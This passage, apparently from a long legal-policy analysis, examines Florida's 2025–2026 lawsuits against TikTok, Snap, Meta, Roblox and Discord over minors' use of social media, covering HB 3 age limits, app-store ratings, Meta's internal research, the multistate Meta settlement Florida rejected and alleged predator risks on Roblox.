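Florida alleges that more than 10% of TikTok's daily users under 16 average at least two hours a day on the app, but gives no exact figure or source. After the state sued, TikTok said it was "continuing to update our platform in Florida in response to state law," according to WPTV's *Florida AG sues TikTok*. The statement suggests that TikTok takes HB 3 seriously, though it is not an admission that the law covers the app. If the state obtains TikTok's usage records, they should settle that question.

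### Whether the company allowed the accounts

The companies' sign-up rules are strong evidence that they let 13-year-olds open accounts. TikTok asks new users for a date of birth and accepts those who claim to be at least 13. When a 13-year-old in Florida enters a true birth date, TikTok therefore has information showing that HB 3 bars the account. The state alleges that TikTok also requires no parental consent for 14- and 15-year-olds. A state investigator opened a Snapchat account with a 13-year-old's birth date.

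The state has a harder case when children lie about their age. It cites a 2025 survey in which 47% of Floridians aged 11 to 13 had Snapchat accounts. Many of the 11- and 12-year-olds probably gave a false age, so the state would have to show that Snap ignored signs of how old they were. The investigator's account does not help with this. It shows what Snapchat permits, but it is not itself a violation because the investigator was an adult posing as a child.

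The state has not said how many unlawful accounts it thinks either company allowed. It alleges only that each has "tens of thousands" of Florida users under 16, a figure that combines children under 14 with 14- and 15-year-olds, who could have accounts with a parent's consent. Because HB 3's penalties depend on the number of violations, the state will eventually need a better count. The Florida Attorney General's Office also misstated the ages for parental consent as 15 and 16 in its announcement, *AG James Uthmeier Launches Lawsuit Against TikTok for Deceiving Parents*, although the complaint correctly gives them as 14 and 15.

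The dates of the accounts could also matter. HB 3 took effect on January 1, 2025, but Walker's injunction barred the state from enforcing the contested parts from June 3 to November 25 of that year. Courts have not settled whether a state can punish conduct that occurred under an injunction if an appeals court later overturns it.

On March 9, 2026, Uthmeier gave companies 30 days to comply with the under-14 ban and 60 days for the rules on older teenagers before he brought more enforcement actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Has Edge in Argument to Enforce Social Media Age Rules* (2026). He sued TikTok about five weeks after the second deadline. Accounts that TikTok still allowed at that point are probably the state's safest evidence, because the company could not plausibly claim to have relied on the injunction or the grace period.

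### The app-store ratings

The FDUTPA claims do not depend on whether HB 3 covers the apps. The state must show that the companies made statements or left out facts in a way that would probably mislead a reasonable parent. The state's main example is the age rating parents see when they download an app.

Apple asks developers how much profanity, sexual content, drug-related material and mature content their apps contain. Until late 2025, a developer answered "none," "infrequent/mild" or "frequent/intense" for each category. Apple then suggested an age rating, and the developer could choose a higher one. Snap and TikTok answered "infrequent/mild" in all four categories and took a 12+ rating. Both apps are also rated "T for Teen" in the Google and Microsoft stores.

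Florida argues that these answers were false and that TikTok should have had Apple's highest rating, 17+. Parents can set a phone to block apps rated above a chosen age, so an app rated too low can get past those controls whether or not the parent reads its description.

The state's investigator registered on Snapchat as a 13-year-old and found intense profanity, advertisements for cannabis vapes and magic-mushroom chocolate, and videos from strip clubs. On TikTok, a test account's search for a slang phrase returned sexual videos. The state also alleges that TikTok's feed shows mature material to 13-year-olds who have not searched for it, and that TikTok exempts song lyrics from its profanity restrictions.

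These examples show that the material is available, but they are weaker evidence that it is common. The state does not say in the public complaints how many videos its investigators watched to find them. A thousand explicit videos could be a tiny share of what teenagers see on a service as large as TikTok. The best evidence would be a record of what a representative sample of 13-year-olds' accounts received over several weeks. The state may have given the court something closer to this, since the public version of the TikTok complaint omits long passages on the subject.

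Florida also relies on an Apple guideline that an app hosting users' content should carry the age rating of its most mature material. If that is the right standard, the state does not need to show that a typical teenager often sees explicit videos. But the guideline is for developers, and claims under FDUTPA depend on what a reasonable consumer would understand. A parent could easily read "infrequent" as describing what a child will probably see.

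Apple's new ratings complicate the TikTok claim further. TikTok now answers "infrequent" for the same categories and has a 13+ rating. Under Apple's definitions, a 13+ app may contain frequent profanity and crude humor, but only infrequent sexual content and drug references. Proof of frequent profanity would therefore show that one of TikTok's answers was wrong, but not that its age rating was wrong. The state says the app should be rated 16+ or 18+, and it will need evidence about sexual content, drugs or mature themes to prove that.

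Under FDUTPA's reasonable-consumer standard, Florida does not have to prove that any particular parent read and relied on a rating. The state argues that parents use app ratings much as they use film ratings. Section 230 is a weaker defense to this claim than to most of the others because Snap and TikTok answered Apple's questions themselves.

New Mexico filed a similar suit against Snap in September 2024, and a court there refused to dismiss it, according to a law firm's analysis, *Florida sues Snap using new social media law and old UDAP theories* (2025). (UDAP stands for "unfair and deceptive acts and practices.") Snap said of the New Mexico suit that it had made "deliberate design choices to make it difficult for strangers to discover minors," according to FOX 35 Orlando's *AG James Uthmeier announces lawsuit against Snapchat*. Snap's statement addresses the allegations about predators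 but not the ones about the age rating.

### Parental controls

The state also accuses both companies of overstating what their safety tools can do. Snap's Family Center shows parents their teenager's contacts and whom the teenager has been messaging. It does not show whether the teenager has seen nude images or drug advertisements, or let parents set time limits. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that only 0.3% of parents with teenagers on Snapchat had set up the controls.

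Snap told parents that the Family Center would help them keep their children safe. A court could find that misleading if the tool leaves out the dangers that parents worry about most. The tool's low use does not make the advertising deceptive, but the 0.3% figure may help the state defend the legislature's finding that parental controls were not working.

The claim about TikTok's Restricted Mode is more specific, and experts for either side could test it directly. TikTok tells people who turn the setting on that they "shouldn't see mature or complex themes." Florida alleges that accounts registered to 13-year-olds still receive sexual content, profanity and drug-related videos with it on.

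### The claim that TikTok targets children

Florida alleges that TikTok deliberately seeks out young users and exploits their lack of self-control. This allegation supports the claims that TikTok's practices are unfair and its violations willful, but it is not a separate count. It could also help the state obtain punitive damages under HB 3.

The most useful evidence comes from TikTok's own documents, in which employees wrote that young users "have minimal ability to self-regulate effectively" and described some of the app's features as "coercive design tactics." A goal stated in another document was to find the time and number of push notifications that would maximize each user's daily use and retention. The Florida Attorney General's Office also alleges that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, offers a version abroad that is less harmful to minors, which would suggest that TikTok could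 make the American app safer.

The state says that TikTok's executives and employees admit that American teenagers are "a golden audience," but the quotation comes from a *New York Times* article published in August 2016, before TikTok launched. It is weak evidence of the intentions of the people who run the app today.

The internal documents also support a claim of deception. In April 2023 TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, said publicly that the company's goal was not to "optimize and maximize time spent." Yet TikTok acknowledged in a company document that its advertising business "encourages optimization for time spent in the app." TikTok could reply that an incentive is not a goal, and that it offers tools for limiting screen time. The state argues that TikTok knew those tools had little effect.

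Some of the older statements may be useful only as background. Florida generally has four years to sue over an FDUTPA violation, but the state quotes a TikTok executive's testimony to Congress from October 2021, more than four years before the suit. Chew's 2023 remarks and the current age ratings fall within the limit.

### The public nuisance count

Florida brought a nuisance claim against TikTok but not against Snap. It asks the court to declare that marketing and distributing TikTok in Florida is a public nuisance under two state statutes and the common law. The state says TikTok has harmed public health and imposed severe costs on Florida, and it wants money and an order to end the harm.

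This count could survive even if TikTok did not meet the usage test or its ratings were accurate. But the state has to prove that TikTok harmed the public, so the disputed research on social media and mental health matters far more here than under HB 3.

The nuisance count is also more vulnerable to a Section 230 defense. Florida blames TikTok partly for showing minors "an endless loop of personalized videos" about subjects such as sex, drugs and self-harm, and users make most of those videos. The state will probably emphasize TikTok's design choices instead.

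Florida stresses that TikTok's recommendation algorithm, in the words of an internal document, "doesn't care about the content." Florida may be trying to weaken a First Amendment defense. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court treated a platform's enforcement of its own content standards as protected expression, but left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behavior. TikTok can point out that it does have content standards, and Florida itself accuses the company of misleading parents about how well it enforces them.

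The state wants TikTok to give up money it made from Florida consumers through deception, and asks for triple and punitive damages. The state has sued six companies and wants each to be liable for the full amount. One is the joint venture that took over part of TikTok's American business in January 2026, in which ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake. Suing all six could also make an order to change the app more effective, because the joint venture is responsible for retraining the algorithm on American data, but the state alleges that ByteDance still owns it.

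### Snap's case returns to state court

Snap moved its case to federal court in May 2025. Its lawyers, including former Florida solicitor general Christopher Kise, argued that HB 3 violates minors' free-speech rights, CBS News reported. They asked Walker to put the case on hold or dismiss it. Walker put off ruling on a hold until he had decided the state's request to return the case to Santa Rosa County, according to Jax Today.

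On August 13, 2025, Walker kept the case in federal court, accepting Snap's argument that its advertising work for federal agencies gave the court jurisdiction. The government had asked Snap to reach Floridians aged 13 to 17, partly through auto-play commercials they could not skip, according to Biometric Update's *Federal judge denies Florida bid to force age assurance on Snapchat*. Closing some of those teenagers' accounts would therefore interfere with the government's campaigns. Auto-play video is one of the features HB 3 is supposed to protect children from.

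Walker refused the state's request for an injunction the same day. In the state's appeal, Snap argued that children have a First Amendment right to speak online about matters of public importance (Minsky, 2026, *Fla. Social Media Ban Violates Teens' Rights, 11th Circ. Told*).

When the appeals judges heard the case on March 10, 2026, they were skeptical of Snap's claim to be acting for the federal government. Judge Robert Luck thought the law required more than a customer relationship. He compared the agencies to someone who buys staplers without telling the manufacturer how to make them, Bloomberg Law reported. Snap's lawyer replied that the campaign was an important government program designed to reach teenagers in a particular way.

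The Eleventh Circuit sent the case back to state court on October 14, 2026, the day it ruled for Florida on HB 3. The two decisions removed both obstacles Walker had placed in the state's way. Florida can now ask a Santa Rosa County judge for a temporary injunction under the state courts' more favorable test. Snap can still argue that HB 3 is unconstitutional as applied to Snapchat, and no court has yet ruled on the FDUTPA claim. No further decision in the case had emerged by early December 2026.

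Snap used the same argument about federal agencies to move a Texas suit over harm to minors into federal court in March 2026, according to Martínez (2026) in *Snap Says Texas Child Harm Suit Would Limit DHS, FDA Work*. The Eleventh Circuit's decision does not bind judges in Texas, but they may find it persuasive.

### TikTok's motion to dismiss

TikTok first responded to the Florida suit by saying it would defend its "strong record on minor safety." It then asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that HB 3 is too vague and violates the First Amendment. The company argued that the law, as applied to TikTok, "shrinks the audiences of willing listeners" that it can reach (Waagmeester, *TikTok wants state's suit dismissed*, September 10, 2026).

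The Eleventh Circuit's ruling a month later made the First Amendment argument harder to win but did not settle it. The appeals court did not decide how HB 3 applies to TikTok, and its decisions do not bind Florida's state courts, although judges there often follow them on federal questions. The vagueness argument is less affected because it was not part of that appeal.

Even if TikTok defeated the HB 3 count, the state could still pursue its age-rating and public nuisance claims, unless the court found separate grounds to dismiss them. No ruling on the motion had emerged by early December 2026.

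## The suit against Meta and the settlement Florida refused

Uthmeier inherited two cases against Meta from Ashley Moody, who sued in federal court in October 2023 and in Pasco County, north of Tampa, in December 2024. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay other states up to $17.1 billion and to limit how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. Uthmeier refused to join the deal, and on October 7 he asked the Pasco County court to impose stricter limits while the state's suit is pending. No trial in either Florida case had been reported by early December 2026.

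### Two cases in two courts

Both cases followed an investigation that Florida helped lead. In November 2021, Moody and other attorneys general began examining the techniques Meta used to make young people open Instagram more often and stay longer, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *AG Moody Leads Investigation into Instagram's Impact on Youth*. The Journal named the other leaders as California, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont, and all seven later settled.

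In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in California. Florida sued separately the same day, in federal court in Tampa. Meta responded that it had tools to protect minors and pointed to "the complexity of mental health" and the many problems teenagers face outside social media, Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported.

The federal suit relies on FDUTPA and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), according to *Attorney General Moody Takes Legal Action Against Meta to Protect Children*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office. COPPA requires a parent's consent before a company knowingly collects personal information from a child under 13. Florida alleges that Meta knew such children were on its platforms and collected their data anyway. States can enforce COPPA only in federal court, so Florida could not have brought the privacy claim in Pasco County.

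The case then joined a large group of similar suits before a federal judge in Oakland, California. Florida's amended complaint, *MDL 3047 Florida Attorney General Amended Complaint*, draws partly on allegations from families' own lawsuits. For example, the parents of a girl in Manatee County say she was "hooked" soon after she started using Instagram and that it harmed her self-image. These accounts help explain the state's concerns, but they are allegations from other cases that Meta can contest.

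In the Pasco County suit, the state seeks an injunction and civil penalties under FDUTPA. It contends that infinite scroll, autoplay and reels (Instagram's short videos) keep children on the apps and can damage their health, and that Meta misrepresented the risks. Moody filed the suit a few weeks before HB 3 took effect, so the state does not seek that law's larger penalties.

### Meta's attempt to end the Pasco County case

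Meta asked Circuit Judge Alicia Polk to dismiss the suit under Section 230 and the First Amendment. Polk refused on October 27, 2025, in a one-page order with little explanation. Meta petitioned Florida's Second District Court of Appeal in late November, WUSF reported.

Companies usually have to wait for a final judgment before they appeal. Meta argued that it should not have to wait, because Section 230 gives it "an immunity from suit". If that is right, a trial would violate Meta's rights even if it won. If Section 230 is only a defense to liability, Meta can raise it at trial and appeal afterward if it loses.

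Meta lost this argument in the federal litigation in August 2026, days before the other states' trial began. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 can protect a company from liability but not from being sued. The court therefore had no jurisdiction over Meta's early appeal, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The decision does not bind Florida courts, and Meta says Florida precedent treats Section 230 as an immunity from suit.

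Earlier in the same litigation, the trial judge dismissed parts of the states' unfairness claims against Meta under Section 230, as the *States Answer Brief* (2025) acknowledged, though much of the case survived. Florida could lose parts of its case in the same way. Its claims about features such as infinite scroll are more vulnerable to this than its claim that Meta misled parents.

### What Meta's own research found

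Uthmeier says Meta told parents its apps were safe even though its own research "showed anxiety, depression, eating disorders, and predators in DMs" (direct messages), according to WFTV's *Florida AG seeks to ban users under 14 from Meta platforms* (2026). The best-known internal studies on these subjects date from 2019 to 2021. The Wall Street Journal published findings from some of them in September 2021, two months before Florida announced its investigation.

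One survey asked teenagers who had recently struggled with a problem whether Instagram made it better, made it worse or had no effect. Among girls with body-image problems, 32% said Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that most of them reported no effect or an improvement. It added that for the other 11 problems on the same slide, including anxiety and loneliness, more affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

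Another study, from 2019, combined detailed work with 40 teenagers and a survey of about 2,500 in the United States and Britain. Of those who had experienced suicidal thoughts, 6% of the Americans and 13% of the Britons traced them to Instagram. Meta said this amounted to about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed, which is a fair correction. But if the survey was representative, 1% of Instagram's teenage users would still be a very large number of people.

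The research on strangers' messages is more direct. In a 2021 Meta survey, about 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant, described the results to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. Meta replied that surveys of users' perceptions were one part of its safety work and had led to features such as warnings about hurtful comments.

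These surveys record what teenagers believed or experienced, so they cannot show how much Instagram changed anyone's mental health. A 2020 project called Mercury came closer to testing cause and effect. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to a filing by school districts that are also suing Meta. Meta ended the project and later said its method was flawed. The participants knew they had given up Facebook, which could have affected their answers. A result about Facebook users in general also may not apply to 13-year-olds on Instagram.

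Florida may not need to settle the scientific dispute to prove its deception claim. A reasonable parent might well want to know that a noticeable share of young teenagers had reported sexual advances in a single week, regardless of the research on depression. The state would still have to connect a particular finding to an assurance that Meta gave while it had that finding.

### Meta's promise to comply with HB 3

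In April 2026 Uthmeier announced that Meta would follow HB 3 from early May and start removing the accounts of Floridians under 14 (Fox News, 2026). The early May start was roughly a month after the deadline Uthmeier had set in March for children under 14, but it met his deadline for 14- and 15-year-olds.

Officials expected Meta to suspend hundreds of thousands of accounts in May, but neither Meta nor the state appears to have published a count of the accounts removed. Without one, it is hard to tell whether Meta looked for children who had lied about their age or mainly closed the accounts of children who had given their real birth date.

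When Uthmeier sued TikTok in June, he said Meta was the only social media company actively complying with Florida's age limits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida sues TikTok for violating state law restricting minors' access to platform*. Four months later he asked a judge to order Meta to keep children under 14 off its platforms. The two positions are compatible if Meta's removals were incomplete, or if the state wants an order that a judge can enforce through contempt. But Meta can reasonably ask why the state needs an emergency order for something Uthmeier said the company was already doing.

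### The August 2026 settlement

The other states' trial against Meta began in Oakland on August 18, 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, and another 25 states expected to follow later in the year. The parties announced a settlement on August 26.

News reports have put the total at about $17 billion, $17.1 billion or nearly $18 billion. The main agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explained that Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion, which brings the total to roughly $18 billion.

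Meta must pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other major social media companies accept comparable protections for young users, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The guaranteed part is about 70% of the possible $17.1 billion total. WPTV's *Florida now the sole state to reject share* described that 70% as payable "upfront", but Meta will pay in annual installments.

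Forty-seven states joined the main agreement, along with the District of Columbia, American Samoa, Puerto Rico and the Northern Mariana Islands. Of the three states that did not join, Texas had its own deal and New Mexico had already won at trial, so Florida was the only state without a settlement or a judgment.

The changes to teenagers' accounts apply to users under 18. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these among the main terms:

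- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift;
- a default block on use from midnight to 6 a.m., which also only a parent can lift;
- no notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. during the school year;
- no visible counts of likes or reactions, and no filters that imitate cosmetic procedures;
- the option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalized;
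- measures to detect users under 18 and to remove children under 13;
- a reply within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content.

The two-hour limit covers Facebook and Instagram combined. Autoplay will be off by default, and teenagers will get a prompt after 15 minutes of scrolling, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida rejects Meta's $18B settlement in federal social media safety lawsuit*.

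Some limits become stricter if other platforms accept similar terms. The daily allowance would fall to one hour, and the overnight block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta would also owe the extra $5 billion, yet it publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join. It said teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another." Meta also has a commercial reason, since it would lose users and advertising to any rival without the same limits.

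The settlement leaves Instagram with several of the features that Florida considers addictive. It covers like counts, autoplay and notifications, but California's summary mentions no ban on infinite scroll or live-streaming. Instagram could therefore make every change in that summary and still be a social media platform under HB 3.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and can report concerns to the attorneys general. Meta must also stop making false or misleading statements about its safety features. On August 26, California described the agreement as subject to court approval, but PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) says the court entered judgment that day. The agreement does not end lawsuits by injured users or school districts.

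### Why Uthmeier refused

Uthmeier objected mainly to the size of the payments, which he called "peanuts" and "a slap on the wrist" for a trillion-dollar company, The Capitolist (2026) reported. The payments are small relative to Meta's revenue. The guaranteed $12.1 billion averages $1.21 billion a year, or about 0.7% of the roughly $165 billion Meta reported for 2024. Uthmeier also said that Meta would pay more to lawyers than to the states, which would require legal fees of more than $12 billion, but he offered no figures.

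His second objection was that the protections were too weak and too short-lived. The daily time limit lasts only five years, while HB 3 has no end date. "Child protection is not a temporary short term goal," Uthmeier told CNBC, according to WDBO. A child who is eight in 2026 will turn 13, the minimum age for an Instagram account in most of the country, around the time the limit expires.

Public reports don't include Florida's share of the settlement, but other states' shares allow a rough estimate. Insurance Journal's *Florida AG Rejects Meta Settlement but Takes $1.2M From Deloitte Over DEI* (2026) reported that Georgia expected about $100 million, which is about $9 per resident. California expected $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, or roughly $38 to $53 per resident. Florida has about 23 million people, so it would have received around $210 million at Georgia's rate and $900 million to $1.2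 billion at California's. Georgia's rate may be the better guide to what Florida turned down, because California was one of the four states already at trial, but Texas got more than $1 billion by negotiating separately.

New Mexico's case is the best evidence for Uthmeier's strategy. The state secured almost $1 billion, or more than $400 per resident, after winning its own trial against Meta earlier in 2026. If Florida did nearly as well, it could collect far more than any plausible share of the settlement. But New Mexico had different judges, laws and evidence, and Florida could lose outright. Meta can also appeal a large judgment, which might delay payment for years.

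Florida also gave up protections that it could have enforced without a trial. Meta may apply the new limits to Florida's teenagers anyway, because running a separate version of Instagram for one state is inconvenient. But Florida has no right under the agreement to enforce those limits or to receive the auditor's concerns. The money could also be used differently. California's share is earmarked for preventing or repairing harm to young people, while FDUTPA penalties go into Florida's general revenue.

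### What Florida asked for in October

Uthmeier filed a request for a temporary injunction in the Pasco County case six weeks after refusing the settlement. The request is 85 pages long, according to MediaPost's *Florida Seeks New Restrictions On Meta Teen Accounts* (2026). Some of what he requested closely resembles the terms he had turned down.

| Subject | Florida's request | Multistate settlement |
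|---|---|---|
| Youngest users | No Florida users under 14 | Meta must identify and remove children under 13 |
| Checking ages | Age verification | "Age assurance" to detect users under 18 and under 13 |
| Daily use | Two hours across all Meta apps | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| School hours | Leave children alone at school | No notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. by default |
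| Sleeping hours | Leave children alone while they sleep | No use from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent allows it |
| Advertising | No third-party ads to users under 18 | No advertising ban in California's summary |
| Direct messages | None after a teenager reaches the daily limit | No such cutoff in California's summary |

The state argued that the settlement shows Meta can verify ages and curb addictive features, Law360 reported. That argument is much stronger for some requests than for others.

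Florida's argument is strongest on the time limits. Meta has agreed to count a teenager's minutes across two apps and lock both after two hours, so it cannot easily call that impossible. It would also accept a one-hour limit if TikTok did the same, so its objection to the stricter limit is commercial rather than technical. Extending the count to "all Meta applications", as WFTV described the request, may be harder. Meta also owns WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads, and would have to recognize when several accounts belong to the same teenager.

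The settlement shows that Meta can change its service during school and sleeping hours. Meta will mute notifications during school but not lock the apps, so a student can still open Instagram in class. If Florida wants a full block during school hours, Meta could probably build one with the same tools it will use overnight. It would be harder to decide how to handle holidays, homeschooled children and students who finish early.

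The settlement is weaker evidence about the under-14 ban because it requires Meta to remove only children under 13. Meta's promise to follow HB 3 is better evidence because it concerns the same age limit in the same state. Meta can easily close the account of a child who gave a true birth date, but finding a 13-year-old who claimed to be 16 is much harder. Software that estimates age from a face is often wrong by more than a year.

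The terms on checking ages also leave room for dispute. "Age assurance" can include estimating age from how someone uses an account. An agreement to look for signs that a user is a minor does not prove that Meta can reliably check everyone's age, or do so without collecting a lot of sensitive data from adults. How much the settlement helps Florida depends on which method the judge is asked to order.

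The published settlement terms do little to support the state's argument on advertising. WFTV reported that the state's request would prohibit ads targeted at teenagers, while MediaPost described a ban on showing any third-party ads to those under 18. Meta could presumably stop showing ads to accounts it has classified as belonging to minors. But it would then earn little from those users directly, and nothing in the summary of the settlement suggests that it accepted such a loss. The ban could still do some good, because Meta would have less reason to encourage teenagers to spend more time on its platforms if it earned nothing from that time.

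The cutoff for direct messages is also technically plausible, since Meta has agreed to lock teenagers out of its apps. It could reduce contact with predators, but only after the two hours are up. It could also stop a teenager from reaching a friend or parent late in the day. That would be more serious if the limit covered WhatsApp, which many families use instead of text messages. HB 3 exempts services that carry only private messages, so the legislature seems to have thought them less dangerous than feeds.

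### The legal obstacles to an injunction

Even if Meta can make every change, the state still has to show that the company probably broke Florida law. Parties settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, and Florida's evidence code generally bars using a settlement offer to prove liability for the disputed claim. The state can argue that it is citing the agreement only to show that its proposed order is practical. That distinction is sensible, but it means the settlement can do little to show that Meta deceived anyone.

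Meta could also point out that Florida filed this suit in December 2024 and waited 22 months to ask for emergency relief. A private plaintiff who waited that long would have trouble claiming urgency. The delay hurts the state less because Florida courts presume irreparable harm when a public body seeks an injunction. But a temporary injunction usually preserves existing conditions, and courts are more cautious about orders that require a defendant to rebuild its product before trial.

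The proposed order would also cover older teenagers than HB 3 does. The Eleventh Circuit's decision a week later supported restrictions on accounts for children under 16, but the advertising ban would apply up to 18. Meta can argue that a judge should not use a general consumer-protection law to add limits that the legislature left out, especially when those limits affect speech. The state can answer that FDUTPA prohibits unfair practices toward consumers of any age and gives courts broad power to stop them.

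Whether parents can extend the time limit is likely to be another point of dispute. The settlement lets them allow a 17-year-old a third hour on Instagram. If Florida's version did not, Meta could argue that it was harsher than the terms 47 states considered adequate and placed a greater burden on speech. If Florida did allow extensions, its two-hour limit would differ from the one in the settlement mainly in which apps it covered and how long it stayed in force.

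On November 5, 2026, WORLD's *Florida receives court win in battle against Meta* (2026) reported a ruling in the state's favor. The ruling may concern Meta's attempt to have the case dismissed, and it does not clearly show that a judge granted the October request. By early December 2026, no hearing date for the injunction and no order setting new limits for Florida's teenagers had emerged.

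## The suits against Roblox and Discord over child predators

Roblox and Discord both let children talk to strangers, and Florida accuses the companies of exposing children to sexual predators. Uthmeier sued Roblox on December 11, 2025, and Discord on October 15, 2026. Although other users commit the crimes, the state argues that the companies are liable because of what they told parents and how they designed their services. By early December 2026, no ruling in either case had emerged.

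### What the state alleges about Roblox

Roblox is a free gaming platform where users create a Lego-like character, play games and chat with other players. Outside creators make most of the games with Roblox's tools, according to the Iowa District Court for Polk County's *Ruling on Motion to Dismiss* (2026) in a similar case. More than 80 million people use Roblox every day, and the company advertises it as the "#1 gaming site for kids and teens," according to The Capitolist's *Florida Sues Roblox, Alleging Platform Enables Child Exploitation* (2025).

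Florida filed its 76-page complaint in rural Baker County, west of Jacksonville. Reports differ on which laws the state invoked. ClickOrlando (2025) named FDUTPA and a Florida statute on protecting children online. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida AG sues Roblox, claiming it misled parents* added COPPA, the federal children's privacy law. But Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida filed lawsuit against Roblox* lists only FDUTPA violations. These accounts are compatible if the state cites the other laws only to support its FDUTPA claim, as it did with COPPA in the OpenAI suit.

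The state alleges that the danger to children begins at sign-up. New users do not have to give a name or an email address, according to MediaPost's *Florida Sues Roblox, Alleges Failure To Protect Children*, and Roblox accepts any birth date they enter. An adult can therefore register as a ten-year-old, and a child can claim to be older to avoid the stricter settings. The state alleges that Roblox already had tools to check identity documents and biometric data but chose not to use them on new accounts because they would reduce sign-ups. If internal documents confirm that, they would be strong evidence that any violation was willful, which FDUTPA requires for civil penalties.

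Adults on Roblox can look for children in games and start chatting with them. Some offer Robux, the currency players buy with real money, in exchange for sexual images, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Issues Criminal Subpoenas to Roblox to Protect Children* (2025). The complaint describes several Florida cases in which adults met minors on Roblox and coerced them into sending explicit pictures, abducted them or sexually assaulted them.

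The state also says that Roblox has too few moderators to handle the reports it receives, and that it introduced voice chat without being able to monitor the conversations. Uthmeier objects to the company's efforts to attract older users, which the state calls "aging up." Roblox has a business reason to keep customers as they grow up, but having more adults on a platform with many young children makes it more important to know which users are adults and which are children.

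A second group of allegations concerns the games. State investigators created accounts for children aged 7, 8 and 10, and all three could immediately enter thousands of games without a parent's approval. These included "Survive the Killer" and games modeled on Jeffrey Epstein's private island. The Capitolist reported that investigators using the 8-year-old's account also reached sexualized material. Some users build "condo games," in which characters simulate sex.

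These tests are good evidence that Roblox does not ask parents for permission, because the investigators gave young children's ages and still got in. They show less about how easily an adult stranger could contact those accounts, which is the more serious allegation. The state also cites thousands of explicit videos of Roblox characters on pornography websites, but other companies run those sites, so the videos are weak evidence about Roblox's own safeguards.

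Florida is seeking civil penalties and restitution for consumers. It also wants a court order requiring effective age verification, limits on adults' contact with children, and tighter screening of games.

### Roblox's reply and its new age checks

Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, said the suit "fundamentally misrepresents how Roblox works," according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Says Roblox Failed to Protect Kids From Predators* (2025). He said the company monitors chats for harmful content, works with the police and does not let users send or receive images in chat. The image ban is a safeguard, but it does not fully answer Florida's allegation that predators use Roblox to find children and gain their trust, then ask for pictures on another app.

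In August 2025, four months before the suit, Roblox said it would strengthen age verification for users who wanted to chat and limit them to talking with people of similar ages, ClickOrlando reported. It also released software that scans conversations for predatory language. Uthmeier dismissed the changes as little more than a Band-Aid.

Roblox's plan is to check users' ages before they can chat, while the state faults the company for not checking at sign-up. If the main danger is contact with adults, a check before chat could remove much of that danger without requiring young children who play alone to prove their age. It would not address unsuitable games. It also depends on accuracy, because an adult whom the software mistakes for a 15-year-old could gain better access to teenagers than before.

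Roblox's improvements may weaken the state's argument for an injunction, but they do not cancel penalties for earlier conduct. They could also help the state show that Roblox could have acted sooner. Roblox would probably answer that the technology improved and that a company should not be penalized for adopting it.

### The criminal investigation

Florida's investigation of Roblox began with a civil subpoena in April 2025. The state asked for records on age checks, chat moderation and children who got around parental controls, and for documents about criminal prosecutions arising from contact in chat rooms, according to the Florida Attorney General.

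On October 20, 2025, Uthmeier also announced criminal subpoenas. The office of the statewide prosecutor, part of the attorney general's department, wanted to know whether Roblox's conduct was helping predators reach children. Uthmeier's office also cited reports that the company had knowingly failed to tell the authorities about child victims. The Florida Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum* (2025) set a response date of December 20, 2025. When he filed the civil suit, Uthmeier said the criminal investigation was continuing, but no charges against Roblox had emerged by early December 2026.

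A prosecution would be much harder to win than the civil case. To obtain civil penalties under FDUTPA, the state can rely on what Roblox should have known, while a charge of helping a predator would ordinarily require proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the company did so knowingly. Section 230 is another obstacle because it can override state criminal law, except in some sex trafficking and prostitution cases. It does not affect federal criminal law.

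### The settlements Florida has not joined

Roblox settled with three other states in April 2026, agreeing to pay Nevada $12.5 million, Alabama $12.2 million and West Virginia $11.1 million (Claims Journal, *Roblox Settles With States for $35.8 Million Over Child Safety*, 2026). Nevada's share included $10 million for activities that get children away from screens (Nevada Attorney General, *Attorney General Ford Announces Legal Agreement with Roblox*, 2026). Alabama said it would spend part of its money on resources for schoolchildren (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Announces $12.2 Million Settlement with Roblox*, 2026).

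The attorneys general emphasized Roblox's promise to verify the ages of all users and to limit adults' ability to contact anyone under 16. Those terms cover two of the three changes Florida wants. If Roblox applies them nationally, the state may get both without winning its case. Florida would still need a court order or a settlement to enforce them itself and to get the third change, tighter screening of games.

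The payments amount to roughly $2.40 per resident in Alabama and $6.30 in West Virginia. At those rates, Florida would receive around $55 million to $145 million. Florida might negotiate a different rate, but these are the best available guides to the value of a settlement. Florida's suit was still pending on April 22, as were those of Tennessee, Texas, Iowa and Nebraska, and no settlement with Florida had emerged by early December.

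### From a game to a private chat

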